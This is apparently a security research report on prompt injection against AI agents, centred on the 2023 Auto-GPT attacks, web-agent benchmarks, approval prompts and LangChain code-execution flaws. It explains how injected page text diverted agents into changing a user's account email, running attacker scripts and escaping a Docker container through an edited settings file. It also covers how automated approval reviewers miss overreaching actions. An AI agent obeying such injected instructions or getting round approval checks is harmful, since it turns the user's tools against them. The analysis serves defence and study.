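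Some attacks succeeded completely. In one test, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a post. The attacker had injected a message that the upvote function had moved, with a link that actually led to the user's account settings. The agent followed the link, entered the attacker's email address and saved the change.

The agents often finished the user's task as well. In one set of tests, o1 was diverted 86% of the time and finished the user's task 70% of the time, so it must have done both in more than half of them. A user who checked only that the thumbs-up appeared would have had no reason to suspect anything.

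Like the attack on Auto-GPT, the team's attack used a link to carry text unaltered to the point where the model chose its next action. Some of the agents kept no memory between pages and saw only the current page, its address and the user's request. The researchers therefore put the attacker's instruction in a link's address, after a symbol that makes the web server ignore the rest. When the agent clicked the link, the instruction stayed in view as part of the address. With GPT-4o and no defensive prompt, this diverted the agent in 62% of tests, compared with 24% when the instruction was in the text of a post.

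The two studies' apparent disagreement about the value of a cover story may well reflect the different problems they faced. WASP's injections pretended that the harmful action was necessary for the user's task. Without the reference to the particular task, the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was diverted fell from 50% to 32%, and for GPT-4o from 23% to 7%. Positive Security diverted GPT-4 without trouble but struggled to make it follow the injected instructions exactly. A cover story may help divert a model but do nothing for its exactness, or even reduce it.

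Neither defence was close to sufficient. OpenAI had trained o1 and GPT-4o-mini to give instructions in tool results the lowest priority, below those of the developer and the user. The team delivered all website text as tool results, but the injections still diverted both models in more than half of the tests. A warning in the developer's prompt did somewhat better, roughly halving the rate at which injections diverted GPT-4o, from 43% to 23% in one setup.

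### Why Auto-GPT's attackers did better

Positive Security's attack on Auto-GPT, a program from 2023, succeeded nine times out of ten, while most web agents hijacked in 2025 failed to do what their attackers wanted. The difference is partly due to effort. WASP used fixed templates that it describes as low-effort, whereas Positive Security spent a day tailoring its text to one program whose code it could read.

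The length of the task probably mattered more. Evtimov and colleagues suggested that realistic attacks are hard to complete because they take many steps, and at each one an agent can make a mistake or return to the user's request. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete five in a row only about a third of the time. Auto-GPT had to get only one or two commands right. An ordinary program then carried out the rest of the attack, without the risk of drifting off task or clicking the wrong button.

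An agent's incompetence protects its user mainly when the attacker needs the agent to do the work. In June 2023, Auto-GPT could hardly summarise a website without supervision, but an attacker who needed it to run only one short script had a good chance of succeeding. Attackers can take this shortcut with agents that can run code, but most of WASP's agents could only click and type on two websites.

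### Whether the gap has closed

Of the models tested in WASP, o1 was the best at ordinary tasks and also the most useful to attackers. The results suggest that the gap between diverting an agent and controlling it would shrink as agents improved, and the team warned that hijacking might become more effective.

Later figures are difficult to compare with these, partly because writers use "attack success" both for diverting an agent and for completing the attack. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16–86%, but that range counts diversions. For o1, the rate of completed attacks was about a fifth of the diversion rate. InjecAgent has a similar limitation because, as Evtimov and colleagues pointed out, the agent could not have carried out some of the attackers' goals in the test, such as causing financial harm.

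The highest recent figures concern coding agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports an evaluation of products including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor in which attacks succeeded 50–80% of the time. If those figures count only completed attacks, they are several times higher than any completion rate in WASP. The gap could exist even if agents have not become better at carrying out long tasks for attackers, because coding agents run commands, as Auto-GPT did, and an attacker may need only one command.

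A public competition in 2026 came closer to a determined attack, because people wrote injections for particular situations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes its 41 scenarios, which the organisers designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Fifteen involved coding agents, 18 involved agents with other tools, and eight involved agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. The organisers placed the injections where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in comments or configuration files.

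Each scenario started mid-conversation, just before the agent read the injected text, and gave the attacker and the agent one turn each. This is a good test of whether an injection diverts the agent, but it is less suited to testing whether a hijacked agent would pursue the attacker's goal through a long session, which WASP's agents usually failed to do. Settling the question would require measuring diversions and completed attacks separately on current agents, with goals that take several steps. The answer may make little practical difference for an agent that can run a script.

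### The model is gone

Nobody can now repeat Positive Security's demonstration exactly through OpenAI's ordinary service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version to shut down on 23 October, along with `gpt-4`, the general name programs used to request the model. The October shutdown went ahead, and by November OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among the models awaiting removal. The same round included customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, according to an email to developers that a member of OpenAI's forum posted under the title *Deprecation notice*.

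The researchers refined their text between 7 and 14 June 2023, so they probably did nearly all of that work on the March version. o1, the model on which WASP's attacks worked best, was due to be retired on the same October day as GPT-4.

OpenAI says in its policy that some developers can arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a researcher with such an arrangement might still be able to run the old model. Others cannot, because OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights. The old versions of Auto-GPT are still public, and it should be possible to connect one to a newer model and give it the same page. This could test whether the program still passes link text into the main loop and whether the newer model obeys it. The test could not show how often GPT-4 objected to `eval` or how many runs the 90% figure was based on.

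## What the approval prompt did and did not prevent

By default, Auto-GPT ran a command only after the user approved it. According to Positive Security, the interface required approval because the agent could stray from its task. The requirement also prevented a hostile page from starting a program by itself. In the demonstration, the user gave the necessary approval before the agent opened the page.

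### The choices at the prompt

On each turn, Auto-GPT printed the model's reasoning and plan, then the next command's name and full arguments. The approval loop in its 2023 code then gave the user four choices. Typing `y` ran the command, and `y -N` ran N commands in a row, starting with that one. Typing `n` closed the program. Auto-GPT treated any other input as feedback, dropping the command and passing the user's words to the model.

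Continuous mode removed the approval prompt. Auto-GPT's *Usage*, a page of the 2023 user guide, marks this mode with a skull and warns that the agent may "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could cap the number of turns or stop the program from the keyboard. Outside continuous mode, users could approve actions in advance, but the code set no upper limit on how many, so typing `y -1000` was close to running in continuous mode.

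### Three approvals for a three-step plan

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a website, and the agent announces that it will open the page, save a summary and finish. The user finds this reasonable and types `y -3`. If the page contains Positive Security's instructions, the session could go like this:

| Turn | What the user expects | What Auto-GPT runs | Approvals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the page | `browse_website` | 2 |
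| 2 | Save the summary | `execute_python_code`, with the attacker's script | 1 |
| 3 | Finish | Any command the model chooses | 0 |

Auto-GPT had stored only the number of approvals, which was three. On the second turn it checked whether any were left, found two, and ran the script. It printed the command but didn't wait, so the script would have started before the user could read the command.

The plan was the model's prediction of the commands it would run, made before it had seen the page. When a user approves a single action, the command on the screen is the one that will run. Approving a plan gives the same protection only if the program then restricts the agent to that plan, and Auto-GPT could not do this.

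Auto-GPT could have asked the model to name its three commands beforehand and stopped at any departure from the list. This check would have caught `execute_python_code` in the example. It would have worked less well against version 0.4.0, where the attack began by saving a file. The user was expecting the agent to save a file on that turn, and nobody could have approved the exact contents in advance because the summary didn't exist yet. The check would have stopped the agent only when it tried to run the file.

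A strict check would also have interrupted many legitimate sessions, because Auto-GPT often searched the web after an error. Positive Security warned against `y -N` partly for this reason.

In the attack on Auto-GPT, the attacker wrote the context that came after permission was given. Later agents have the same difficulty with permission given ahead of time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

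### Forged messages on the console

Auto-GPT ran in a text-only terminal window and used colours to mark different kinds of system message. Terminals change text colour, move the cursor or clear the screen when they receive control characters, which are invisible codes mixed in with the text. Positive Security found a flaw, CVE-2023-37275, that might let a web page get these codes into Auto-GPT's output and imitate a system message, perhaps an instruction to authorise the next several commands.

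The codes reached the screen through the model's output. JSON can write control characters using ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. The attacker had to get the model to repeat this written form in one of the fields for its thoughts, such as the plan. Auto-GPT then decoded the JSON, which turned the written form into a real control character, and printed the result.

The researchers turned the text of a plan green, but they had difficulty getting a particular string into the right field. They looked for a more reliable and extensive version of the attack and did not find one. Even a perfectly forged message would not have approved anything, because the user still had to type the answer. In the 2023 code, Auto-GPT also printed the real command after the model's thoughts, so the user would probably have seen it just below the forged message.

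Kim and colleagues say that Auto-GPT passed the characters directly from the page to the console, and that the attacker did not need to hijack the model. Positive Security and the project's own advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-r7f7-qrrv-3fjh*, both say that the model had to repeat them. Their earlier account fits the details better. Without the decoding step, the written-out form would have appeared on the screen as harmless text. The need to go through the model also explains why the researchers got no further than a change of colour.

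GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 3.1 out of 10, or low, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023). NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gave it 4.3, or medium, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023). The two assessments differ only in attack complexity, which GitHub rated high and NVD rated low. The researchers' difficulties support GitHub's rating.

### A user who read every command

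The approval prompt blocked the attack for users who read each command and approved them one at a time. In the version shown in the video, Auto-GPT would have displayed the attacker's script and waited for approval. A user who had asked for a summary had no reason to expect a Python script, so they could have refused it without understanding the code. Positive Security reported no way to run code without the user's authorisation.

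Users had to read more carefully in version 0.4.0, because the request to save a script showed its contents but the request to run it showed only a filename. Someone who had skimmed the first request would have learned little about the script from the second.

The user's task also affected how easy the attack was to spot. Someone who had asked Auto-GPT to write software would have seen Python scripts all the time, and might have mistaken a line that downloaded something for part of the installation. To catch the attack, this user would have needed to understand code well and read it carefully at every turn.

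### How carefully people read requests

No figures exist on how Auto-GPT's users answered its approval prompt, but researchers and companies have since studied people who use coding agents, which also ask for permission to run commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. These figures are weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. A better test is how people respond to a request they should refuse.

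Anthropic commissioned a test of permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

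The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result while announcing an automated replacement for manual approval, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. Still, the testers would have had to be several times more careful on their own machines for the prompt to be a dependable barrier. The decline over a session is a particular problem for agents like Auto-GPT, which could take dozens of turns on a simple task.

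*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for this, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

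Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may only mean that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the finding gives little support to the idea that warning people is enough. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with access to sensitive data or destructive actions, and their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. An injected command can therefore receive less scrutiny if it looks like a routine step in a task the user already trusts the agent with.

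Some users stop answering requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users chose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by naming a Python file to be run without showing its code. Auto-GPT's `execute_python_file` had the same defect.

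People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can correct a task that is going wrong, but it would have done little against Positive Security's script, which needed only a moment.

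### Asking less often

Developers have responded by reducing the number of requests. The simplest method is to let users save a rule that permanently allows a command, but people write these rules too broadly. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of the rules permitted any Python program. On Auto-GPT, a rule like that would have let the attacker's script run without asking the user. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, reduces this risk a little by splitting a compound command into its parts and storing a separate decision for each, as Kim and colleagues describe.

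Other products have the user approve a whole plan. People seem to examine plans more closely, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual permission requests. But they may be rejecting plans that don't do what they wanted, which is easier to judge than whether a command is safe. Reviewing a plan also cannot reveal an injection on a page that the agent has yet to read.

Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, uses a separate model to answer approval requests in the user's place. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. In the Auto-GPT example, it would receive a request for a summary followed by a script that downloads and runs a program. The injected text could not reach it directly, which avoids part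 of the weakness of a filter that has to read the hostile page.

In Anthropic's test with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic reported that it did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for instance because they had approved a similar one earlier. Auto-GPT's counter had a cruder form of this flaw, because a single approval covered a set number of later commands, whatever they were.

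An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also tested auto mode against prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so auto mode had few attacks left to stop. The attacks had also been developed against an older model. Rehberger's attack on auto mode suggests that someone who targets the system directly can do much better. Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

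Asking users to write their own rules may not help much. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote beforehand blocked fewer unwanted actions than either per-action approval or automated review. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them at the time.

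A sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, makes many approval requests unnecessary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in the version that Kim and colleagues examined, runs shell commands in a sandbox with access to the working folder and no network connection. It asks the user for approval only when a command would exceed those limits. In that sandbox, Positive Security's short script could not have downloaded the second script without another request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%, but cautions that this keeps users safe only when the sandbox is correctly configured.

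## How code in the container reached the host

Positive Security's web page started a script inside a container, where it could not reach the user's other files and programs. To reach the host, an attacker had to change something that the host would load later. On one kind of installation, the script could edit the container's settings. On another, a hostile page could get the model to overwrite part of Auto-GPT. Both changes took effect only when the user restarted Auto-GPT.

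### A container with access to its own settings

Docker Compose starts containers according to a settings file, `docker-compose.yml`. The file lists the host folders to mount, sets the program to run and can give the container extra privileges. Docker enforces the resulting limits while the container runs, but Compose reads the file again at every start.

Auto-GPT's code repository included a settings file that mounted the whole project folder into the container with write access. The file was in that folder, so any program in the container could edit it. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2023-37273.

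Positive Security's attack continued from the point where the short script had downloaded the longer one:

1. The longer script replaces the settings file. The new version mounts the host's entire disk, requests extra privileges and names a program of the attacker's choice to start in place of Auto-GPT.
2. The script interrupts Auto-GPT, which stops the container.
3. The user starts Auto-GPT again with the usual command.
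4. Compose reads the new file, and the attacker's program gains control of the host.

The researchers' program only opened a dialog box on the host's screen that showed the name of the account the program was running under and a list of the machine's containers. A real attacker could have copied the user's files or installed something permanent.

This is usually called a Docker escape, although the attack did not exploit a bug in Docker. Docker gave the container the access specified in the altered file. Replacing the container with a clean one, normally the safe response to a suspicious program, would not have helped, because the altered file was on the host and took effect when a new container started.

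The attack required the user to restart Auto-GPT, which Positive Security called "minimal user interaction". To the user, Auto-GPT had quit in the middle of a task, and many people would have run the same command again.

### The repository's file and the official one

The flaw affected versions before 0.4.3, but only on installations that used the repository's settings file. The official Docker instructions told users to create their own settings file and download a ready-made copy of Auto-GPT. The file given in Auto-GPT's setup guide mounts three folders, for the agent's work, data and logs. A hostile script in a container set up this way could have damaged the user's reports, but it could not have reached the settings file.

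The vulnerable users had instead copied the repository to their computer and run Compose from its top folder. Auto-GPT's developers pointed out in their advisory that this used a different file from the official one. Positive Security thought some people, especially those working on the code, probably did it anyway, but did not estimate how many.

The mistake would have been easy to make. A version of the setup guide from about mid-2023 has one section on copying the repository and a later one on running with Docker, which tells readers to use Compose in their "Auto-GPT folder". Someone who followed both sections in order would have ended up with the repository's settings file, and the guide does not mention that the files differ.

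The guide also offers a plain Docker command, introduced with "If you dare", that mounts the whole project folder as writable. This command doesn't read the Compose file, so the attack would not have worked in the same form. But a script could still have altered Auto-GPT's code in the folder, and the altered code would have run in the next session.

### A file name that led out of the workspace

When Auto-GPT ran directly on the host, it ran each Python script the model wrote in a separate container that could access little beyond the workspace, the folder for the agent's files.

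Version 0.4.1 introduced `execute_python_code`, for which the model supplied a script and a filename. Auto-GPT saved the script under that name on the host, with the permissions of the user's own account, and then started a container to run it. Auto-GPT's advisory confirms that the program did not check the name before saving the file.

CVE-2023-37274 is a path traversal flaw, meaning that a file name could include directions to folders outside the workspace, such as an instruction to go up two levels. Saving the model's script under such a name could overwrite any other Python file, including Auto-GPT's main program. The running session would have continued as before, because Python had already loaded the old version. At the next start, the attacker's code would have run on the host, outside any container.

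The script therefore never had to break out of its container, because Auto-GPT did the damage when it saved the script, before the container started. In an early version of AutoGPT's *execute_code.py*, the container could read the workspace but not write to it. This kept a running script from changing the files there, but did not restrict where Auto-GPT saved the script beforehand.

Auto-GPT already had a suitable check, which by default kept `write_to_file` inside the workspace, but the new command saved files without it. The release that added this flaw came five days after the researchers sent the project their first findings.

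The evidence is stronger for the Docker escape than for the file-name attack. Positive Security published the script for the escape, but only described the file-name attack and gave no success rate for it. GPT-4 would have had to copy an odd-looking file name exactly, along with the code, and it had often made mistakes with such details. A user who read the command before approving it could also have noticed the name.

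Sources disagree about which version first had the flaw. Positive Security's summary and timeline give 0.4.1, while the overview table in the same post gives 0.4.0. The table is almost certainly wrong, since the vulnerable command first appeared in 0.4.1, according to the advisory. It may have meant versions after 0.4.0. OSV's *Python code execution sandbox escape in non-docker version in Auto-GPT* (2023) lists every earlier version back to 0.1.0 as affected. A security scanner that relied on this entry could warn users about a command their version did not have. The flaw was in the released program for nine days, from 19 June to the release of 0.4.3 on 28 June.

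An attacker needed neither flaw to reach the host if the user ran Auto-GPT there and had switched on the optional command-line commands, because those commands ran without isolation. Users could restrict these commands with a list of allowed or forbidden ones, but Positive Security found the list easy to bypass.

### The severity scores

GitHub and NVD scored both flaws out of 10. Each score combines eight ratings, including how difficult the attack is, whether it needs a user to do something and how much harm it can cause.

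| Flaw | GitHub | NVD | How NVD's ratings differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37273, the settings file | 8.1 | 8.8 | No user interaction; high instead of low effect on availability |
| CVE-2023-37274, the file name | 7.6 | 7.8 | No user interaction; low instead of high complexity; scope unchanged |

All four scores count as high. GCVE's record of the Docker escape (2023) gives the figures for the settings-file flaw, and GCVE's *Python code execution sandbox escape in non-docker version in Auto-GPT* (2023) gives those for the file-name flaw. NVD's data lists GitHub's score for the file-name flaw as 7.5, which matches the result of applying the standard formula to GitHub's ratings.

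GitHub and NVD scored the settings file vulnerability differently, mainly because they disagreed about whether the attack required a user to act. Changing that rating alone would raise GitHub's score from 8.1 to 8.7. The remaining difference from NVD's 8.8 comes from the rating for availability, which measures how far an attack can stop the system from working. GitHub's rating for user action fits the facts better, because the attack failed unless someone restarted Auto-GPT. NVD may have been right about availability, since an attacker who controls a computer can also shut it down.

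NVD's changes to the score for the file name partly cancel each other out. It rated the attack as easier and as needing no user interaction, which raises the score, but it also rated the scope as unchanged, which lowers it. An unchanged scope means that the attack stays within the permissions of the faulty program. If NVD had rated the scope as changed, its score would have been 8.8, the same as for the settings file.

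GitHub and NVD's disagreement about scope depends on what counts as the faulty program. GitHub apparently treated the container as the faulty program, and the attacker's code did end up outside it. But the fault was in Auto-GPT, which ran on the host and already had permission to change its own files. On that view, the attack crossed no boundary and NVD's rating is reasonable.

NVD's analysts have given brief reasons for similar changes to other companies' ratings. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc. as of 08/17/2023* (2023), they ruled out user interaction because they had not identified any, and left the scope unchanged because they saw no sign of an attack crossing a security boundary. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025), they raised an availability rating because the description listed no limiting factors. They probably reasoned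 similarly about Auto-GPT. Both public descriptions contain the phrase "the next time Auto-GPT is started", but a reader could easily miss that a person has to start it.

GitHub and NVD agreed that the attacker needed local access and some existing privileges. That fits someone whose code is already running in the container, but the owner of a web page has neither. The scores therefore describe the damage that could follow a successful prompt injection and leave out the work of getting the model to follow the page's instructions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed both flaws in October 2024. It recorded no exploitation of either but rated the possible technical impact as total.

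### Why running outside Docker isolated scripts better

For scripts the model had written, running Auto-GPT in Docker was in one important way less safe than running it on the host. People who used Docker presumably expected the reverse, and Positive Security found this ironic.

| | Docker, repository's file | Docker, official file | Directly on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model's scripts ran | Beside Auto-GPT | Beside Auto-GPT | In a fresh container |
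| Could a script read the OpenAI key? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Host files a script could change | The whole project folder | Work, data and logs | At most the workspace |
| Published route to the host | Settings file, before 0.4.3 | None | File name, 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 |

In an early copy of the code on Hugging Face, Auto-GPT checks whether it is already running in a container before it runs the model's script. If it is, it runs the script as an ordinary process in the same container. Otherwise, it uses Docker to start a new container with little more than Python in it.

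By default, a program inherits the settings of the program that started it, and Auto-GPT's settings included the user's OpenAI key. Users who followed the setup guide put their keys for other services in the same place. With network access, a hostile script could have sent all these keys to an attacker immediately, without waiting for a restart, even on the official Docker installation, which had no known route to the host.

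The developers had a sensible reason for the test, since a script that is already in a container cannot easily harm the host. AG2's *Code execution in docker* (2024) announced the same exception for AutoGen, another program for building agents, which would run generated code in a container by default unless AutoGen was already in one. But when Auto-GPT shared a container with the scripts it ran, the container did not protect Auto-GPT's keys and program code from those scripts.

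To start a second container from inside the first, Auto-GPT would have needed access to the host's Docker service, which is risky because that service normally runs with full administrative rights. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a tool for confining agents that gave the agent this access. A user reported that the agent could then have Docker create a new container with the host's whole disk mounted inside. None of the tool's other restrictions applied to the new container. In response, the developer disabled Docker access unless users switch it on.

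Running Auto-GPT on the host let the agent use Docker while keeping Docker out of reach of the model's scripts. In version 0.4.0, with the default settings, this was probably the better way to contain a hostile script. Users still had to install Docker, since Auto-GPT by default would not run Python scripts without it. But the unchecked file name made this setup considerably worse, because Auto-GPT itself could access everything the user could.

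### Files that controlled the next run

In both cases, the agent or its scripts could write to a file that controlled what happened at the next start. One file set the container's limits and the other was the agent's own program, so the container offered little security against code that could change them.

The delay also bypassed the approval prompt. A user had to approve the command that ran or saved the attacker's script, but restarting Auto-GPT required no approval. The attacker's code would have replaced the program that displays the prompt, so even a user who had become more careful since the last session would not have been asked to approve it.

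The fix for the Docker escape made the settings file read-only inside the container. A user later noted on GitHub that Compose still mounted the rest of the project folder, and suggested mounting only the folders whose contents people needed to keep. That would follow the official file and avoid having to find every dangerous file one by one.

Coding agents had a similar weakness two years later. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) examined eight widely used agents and found 15 security issues. It does not name the products because the vendors were still dealing with the reports. By chaining these issues, an attacker could run arbitrary commands through five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the computer through four. The attacks began when the user or agent fetched material from the web, and they needed no approval from the user.

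Two of the agents had faults that closely resemble Auto-GPT's. One kept its setting for user approval in a project file that it could change without asking. The other could edit a file of commands that ran when it started an additional tool. Most of the agents restricted writing outside the project folder, but the dangerous files were inside it.

The attack on Auto-GPT required the user to restart the program. In the agent with the editable approval setting, the change took effect during the same session, so an attacker could then run commands immediately. The researchers showed that these chains of faults worked but did not measure how often, so the study is good evidence that the weakness existed but gives little indication of how likely an attack was to succeed.

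Other people had already reported both settings-file faults to the vendors, so they cannot have been very hard to find. Vendors classed some of Lee and colleagues' other findings as intended behaviour because the user sets the attack in motion. The researchers replied that the user only has to do something ordinary, such as search the web or copy a code repository. In the Auto-GPT attack, the user likewise only asked for a summary and restarted a program that had stopped.

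Lee and colleagues recommended running coding agents in containers, while acknowledging that containers take effort to set up and manage. Auto-GPT's case shows that the container's settings must also be kept where the agent cannot write. This is hard to arrange for a coding agent because users often want it to edit a project's settings. A developer can block changes to the few files that affect security, but has to know which files those are, and a new feature can add another.

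### What the language model added

The writable settings file and the unchecked file name were ordinary software faults, of kinds programmers knew about long before language models, and the usual fixes work. Developers often mount a whole project folder during development, which does little harm if the container runs only code they chose. But Auto-GPT's container also ran scripts that a model had just written, possibly after reading a stranger's web page.

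Auto-GPT also needed to check the file name, as programmers learn to do when a stranger uploads a file to a website. Although the model can look like part of the program, it chose the name from a context that might include an attacker's text. The check would have been useful even without an attacker, since the model could have picked the name of an important file by mistake.

The vulnerability records classify both flaws as code injection. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023) reproduces the standard advice for that category, which includes accepting only input known to be good. Developers can easily apply this to a file name, for example by allowing only letters and numbers, but not to the script itself, because the user wants the agent to write programs that nobody specified in advance.

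Auto-GPT's developers fixed the file-name flaw the day after they learned of it and the settings-file flaw within two weeks. Hostile code could no longer reach the host by those routes, but a web page could still get the model to run such code.

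## LangChain components that ran model output as code

Developers built many early agents, including Greshake and colleagues' February test assistant, with LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to data and tools. Some of its ready-made components ran model-written code without waiting for the user's approval. Auto-GPT's commands for running code waited for approval by default and had obvious names, but a developer who only wanted a calculator from LangChain might not have realised that it included a Python interpreter.

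NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) describes flaws in three of these components. The company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, confirmed all three. The flaws were in LangChain "chains" that NVIDIA thought LangChain provided largely as examples. Applications that used only LangChain's core, which had the tools for building chains and connecting them to outside services, were unaffected.

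A chain follows a fixed series of steps. It inserts the user's words into a prewritten prompt, sends the prompt to a model, turns the answer into a call to another program or service, and tidies up the result. An agent can use a chain as one of its tools.

### A calculator with a Python interpreter

Language models could be unreliable at arithmetic, so LangChain's arithmetic chain had the model write a program to do the sum. If a user asked for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, the chain did the following:

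1. It put the question into a prompt that asked for Python code to solve it.
2. The model returned a short program.
3. The chain passed the program to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code.
4. The chain returned the program's output as the answer.

To attack the chain, a user replaced the question with an instruction to repeat some Python code exactly. The model repeated the code, and the chain ran it. NVIDIA's example displayed the contents of a file, but nearly any other program would have worked. The flaw is CVE-2023-29374, and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2023-29374* (2023).

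The design relied on the prompt to keep the model to mathematics. It placed the user outside the trusted part of the application and the model and interpreter inside it, so the chain did not check the model's programs before the interpreter ran them. But an injected instruction can override the prompt and dictate the program, so the trust boundary actually lay between the model and the interpreter.

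The chain was also risky without an attacker. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a developer's blog post from July 2023, points out that a model might write harmful code by mistake and damage a working service. The post describes prompt injection as much worse, because it lets an attacker choose the damage.

### Web requests and database queries

The other two chains had the same structure but passed the model's output to different services. One answered questions by writing a URL to request data from an online service, based on the developer's description of that service. NVIDIA's team entered text that announced a new query and gave a different URL, and the chain fetched that URL instead. This is server-side request forgery (CVE-2023-32786), which matters because the request comes from the company's server, which can often reach internal systems that are closed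 to the public.

The database chain turned a question into an SQL command and ran it. An attacker could make it run a command of their choice by telling the model to disregard the earlier prompt (CVE-2023-32785). Parameterised queries could not protect the chain, because they require the programmer to write the command in advance, and the chain was designed to have the model write it.

A developer could still limit the damage by giving the chain a database account with read-only access to certain tables. The July blog post recommends this and says that anyone who deploys such a chain should treat it as giving users a direct SQL console.

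### Six months of reports

Someone reported the arithmetic flaw publicly on LangChain's GitHub page on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA's team was one of several to find the flaw independently. It requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it promptly. On 20 April, the team told LangChain about the other two flaws.

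On 31 July, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. LangChain said it had started as a highly experimental project and now wanted to separate the riskier uses from the rest. NVIDIA published its analysis in August, with the LangChain team's approval.

By then LangChain's developers had already replaced `exec` in the arithmetic chain with a function from numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions. According to a user in a GitHub issue, they had discussed running the code in a sandbox but ran into technical difficulties. NVIDIA lists 0.0.141 as the first version with the fix. The July blog post says that the flaw still had no official mitigation, probably because its author relied on the public vulnerability records.

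The repair did not last because the numexpr function passed its input to Python's `eval` without checking it, so input meant to be arithmetic could still contain an attack. According to Miggo's *CVE 2023 39631*, an entry in the security company's database, the arithmetic chain used this function, and numexpr later began rejecting input with certain characters. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version.

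In October 2023, LangChain added a chain for symbolic mathematics, which relied on another library function that used `eval`. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) recorded that flaw almost a year later. Developers who had learned to avoid `exec` could easily miss these later cases, because neither function's name suggested that it could run a program.

### A repair that only moved the code

Arithmetic was easy to secure because a calculator doesn't need general-purpose code. LangChain also offered agents that answered questions about a spreadsheet by writing Python for pandas, a library for handling tables. The GitHub user who described the arithmetic fix doubted that it would work for these agents. Even a rule that allowed only pandas commands would let an attacker use pandas to read and write files.

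Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, was trying out one of these agents as a way for people to query its ratings, and asked the firm Include Security to review the application. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* reports that the reviewers found a known flaw, CVE-2023-39659, for which the official advice was to upgrade to LangChain 0.0.325 or later. They wondered how anyone could have fixed the problem, so they looked at the code. One function's name suggested that it made the model's code safe, but it only removed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code.

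The supposed fix was to mark the agent as deprecated and move it to the experimental package. The published attack still worked on the latest version. Include Security also found three GitHub discussions of proper fixes, such as sandboxes and restricted versions of Python, that a bot had closed for inactivity.

The move helped somewhat, because developers now had to install the risky code deliberately. The experimental package's description, reproduced in Socket's *LangChain Experimental*, warns that parts of the package may be dangerous outside a sandbox and that a component without a warning is not necessarily safe. But a company that relied on the vulnerability databases would have concluded that an upgrade had removed the flaw. Consumer Reports began looking for approaches that did not need a Python interpreter.

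### When fetched text could reach a chain

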